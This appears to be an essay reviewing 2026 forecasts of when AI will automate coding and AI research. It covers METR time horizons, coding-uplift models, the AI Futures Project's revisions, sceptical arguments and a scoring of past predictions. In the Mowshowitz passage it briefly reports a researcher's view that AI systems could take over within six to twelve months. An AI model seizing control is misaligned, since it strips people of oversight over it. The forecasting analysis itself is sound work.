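Even after this change, Greenblatt's median for AI R&D parity was early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's. He warned that his numbers were unstable, and he had shifted them towards later dates in the week before he published them.

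In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, including coming up with the ideas, by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, some of whom generally expect faster progress than she does, told her this seemed a bit high. In March, she wrote that 10% felt about right again. She published no lower figure in between, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

Cotra cited METR's results first and then the autonomous builds. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, and had done it better than most people expected. The biggest change in her view was that she no longer saw a solid trend showing that automation would not happen in 2026. She still thought it much more likely in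 three to five years, because research needs judgement and creativity that models lacked.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates in April mainly because of METR's data. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

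A rough calculation shows which of Kokotajlo's changes mattered more. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. Getting from there to three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.3 doublings, which is 68 months at his old rate and 49 at his new one. Lowering the requirement to one year brings it down to 43 months. The faster doubling time therefore saves about three times as much as the lower requirement. (His actual forecast is earlier than this because the project's model also lets doublings get shorter over time.)

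Kokotajlo said he lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That model wrote the compiler, so the build may have influenced him, but the project does not mention the build. It cites the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release, and the fact that some company researchers it respects kept predicting automated research even sooner.

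### From time horizons to coding uplift

Four months later the project stopped relying on horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had lowered his own requirement by two thirds after one impressive model, which illustrates how little there was to base it on. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and small differences there lead to very different dates.

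The August forecast combines three methods of predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive. One still uses horizons. Another uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method requires a guess at what the company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. The third, which gets the most weight, uses coding uplift. Uplift is harder to measure than a horizon, but the project finds it easier to estimate how large it would be when the Automated Coder arrives, and thinks its growth is closer to a steady exponential.

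The simple version of the uplift method subtracts one from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. It then assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, counted from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

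| Input changed | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| present uplift 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| present uplift 1.6 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| present uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| doubling time 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| final uplift 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
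| final uplift 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Most of these alternatives have some support. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift, based on a METR study that probably missed the people AI helps most. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in the spring. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt thought the true gain in labour productivity then was about 1.6. The project's full model gives a final uplift of 32, which its authors think is a little high.

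Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, because by then uplift is growing by several units a month. The doubling time matters more, since the whole wait is proportional to it, but the evidence for it is poor. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The first survey figure is also a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean, so some of the growth may come from comparing different measures.

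Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The match between the methods is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's prediction before he set his uplift inputs.

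His co-authors trusted the model less. Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction in 2025, when the model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030, and he now thinks his looks closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. All three were forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as the technology allowed, so government limits or a voluntary pause would make the dates later.

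Software builds can affect this calculation only indirectly. A better compiler written by agents, for example, would change the forecast only if it changed someone's view of how much AI helps engineers.

### The revision of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the August forecast less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would also arrive before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher also has to qualify as an Automated Coder, so their dates for that milestone must have moved to 2027 or earlier too.

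The forecasters changed their minds for many reasons, but the biggest was METR's report. They calculate from it that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

The authors then made new forecasts in several ways. In one, they assumed that progress would continue at its recent pace, without further acceleration, and extended the growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line. This put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending the uplift reported by staff gave mid-2028.

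They also reran their August model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November. The median date in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because growth between May and November was then slower than in most of the futures they had first kept.

This filtering is a sensible way to update a model, but the result is fragile because it relies on a small, unusual fraction of the model's futures, selected with a number that METR itself considers uncertain. METR would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast, including the part that AI did not cause. When a noisy measurement gives a result that a forecaster thought very unlikely, the true value probably lies between the forecast and the measurement. If 1.7 is correct, the model was badly wrong about something,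 and the futures that pass the filter may share the mistake. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion, and say they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

Cotra reacted similarly to METR's report. If researchers are already getting about ten times as much done and each gain speeds up the next, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to *superintelligence* (AI that is far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. She presents this as what the trend implies, rather than as her own median forecast.

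Others changed their dates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody tries to slow progress, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, but he thinks many of them were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

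### The case for later dates

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI will automate its own research. They doubt that this would quickly produce AI that can do everything else, because a company also needs data from law, medicine and other fields that AI research cannot supply. METR did not study whether it would, so these people have no reason to change their dates because of the report.

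Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, so Anthropic probably did. If it had twice as many of these chips as its earlier trend would predict, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, according to Greenblatt's model.

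Tadepalli also challenges the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. Cotra's explainer compared the reported 12 with the roughly 10 that METR's result seems to require, and Tadepalli's own explainer had used 7. He now points out that an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Asked a similar question, OpenAI's staff said they would have given up 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. Under the same assumptions, these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up progress by only 10% to 12%.

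The survey probably understates the effect, because OpenAI asked about using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is higher than 1.3 but does not accept that it is much higher.

His two explanations, a factor of 1.24 from experiments and 1.12 from AI, multiply to about 1.4. This matches METR's estimate when it includes models from every developer, but it is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9 and just below the range around that estimate. So his account works if Anthropic's own index overstates the change. If the index is right, AI or extra chips must have contributed more than he assumes.

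Tadepalli's last evidence is Google DeepMind, whose new models have caught up on public benchmarks. Its published data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance determined which company led, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. He concedes that Anthropic's unreleased models may still be well ahead.

Other sceptics object to extrapolation itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI which improves AI will make progress faster and faster. In Naam's earlier comparison, horizons on company work were 33 to 41 times shorter than on METR's tasks. This suggests that a forecaster who extends a benchmark trend may be starting from a level that agents have not reached in ordinary work.

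A reader of Todd's article on acceleration disputed the assumption that doublings of the horizon get easier. The reader argued that, if this were true, a junior developer who had learned to do projects of several weeks should soon be about as good as a senior one at planning years of work on a million-line program, which is "clearly not how it works". The comparison is imperfect, since agents can work in large numbers and keep much fuller records than people. But the objection fits Steve Newman's position that software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can lead projects of at least 100 person-years. Newman gives a condition rather than a date, which avoids extrapolating from small projects to large ones but makes his view harder to score.

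### How earlier predictions turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the broadest review of recent forecasts, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

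Todd's own predictions were mixed in accuracy. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, and AI scored 53% a year before then. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 looked about right in October. Most forecasters had predicted three hours, which AI had exceeded by April. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

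He traces many of his errors to early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

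These results are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts about benchmarks and mathematics, but a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for an Automated Coder, because the biggest surprises came on work whose answers a computer or an expert can check. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

In March, Cotra predicted that the AI time horizon on METR's kind of tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cited this prediction in May as a reasonable expectation, after the horizon had risen from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours. METR's latest figure is up to 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would pass 100 hours around June 2027, about half a year later than Cotra predicted.

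But METR now uses new and harder tasks to measure the time horizon. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 70 hours by late November and between 90 and 100 by the end of December, almost exactly what Cotra guessed. METR got 27 hours because the tasks were harder, because the 12-hour estimate was too high, or both. Her prediction is failing on the published numbers, although she may have been right about the speed of progress.

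Greenblatt's prediction of a horizon of years to decades on easily checked tasks has not been scored, because nobody has measured that horizon. The most relevant case is the Bun port, which its creator's estimate puts at about three person-years of human work. The agents cost well under what that work would have cost. The port shows that agents can complete at least one project of that size with someone watching closely, but a 50% horizon of three person-years would require them to complete about half of all reasonably difficult projects of that size.

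Whether Greenblatt was right to expect faster progress in 2026 than in 2025 also depends on the measure. METR's horizons have doubled no faster than they did in 2025, but Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown nearly twice as fast since that October. He had an index of that kind in mind, so he was probably right in the sense he meant, at least about Anthropic.

Estimates also differ on whether progress is behind or ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the project put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario started in April 2025 and had coding automated early in 2027, so progress at three quarters of its pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid 2027. But in November the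 same group calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Both grades can be right because they measure different things. The first averages many predictions, including benchmarks, computing power and public attention, some of which were far too high. The second covers only how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Even before November, the scenario was too low on some measures. In the scenario, the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The scenario's prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects into one has apparently not come true either.
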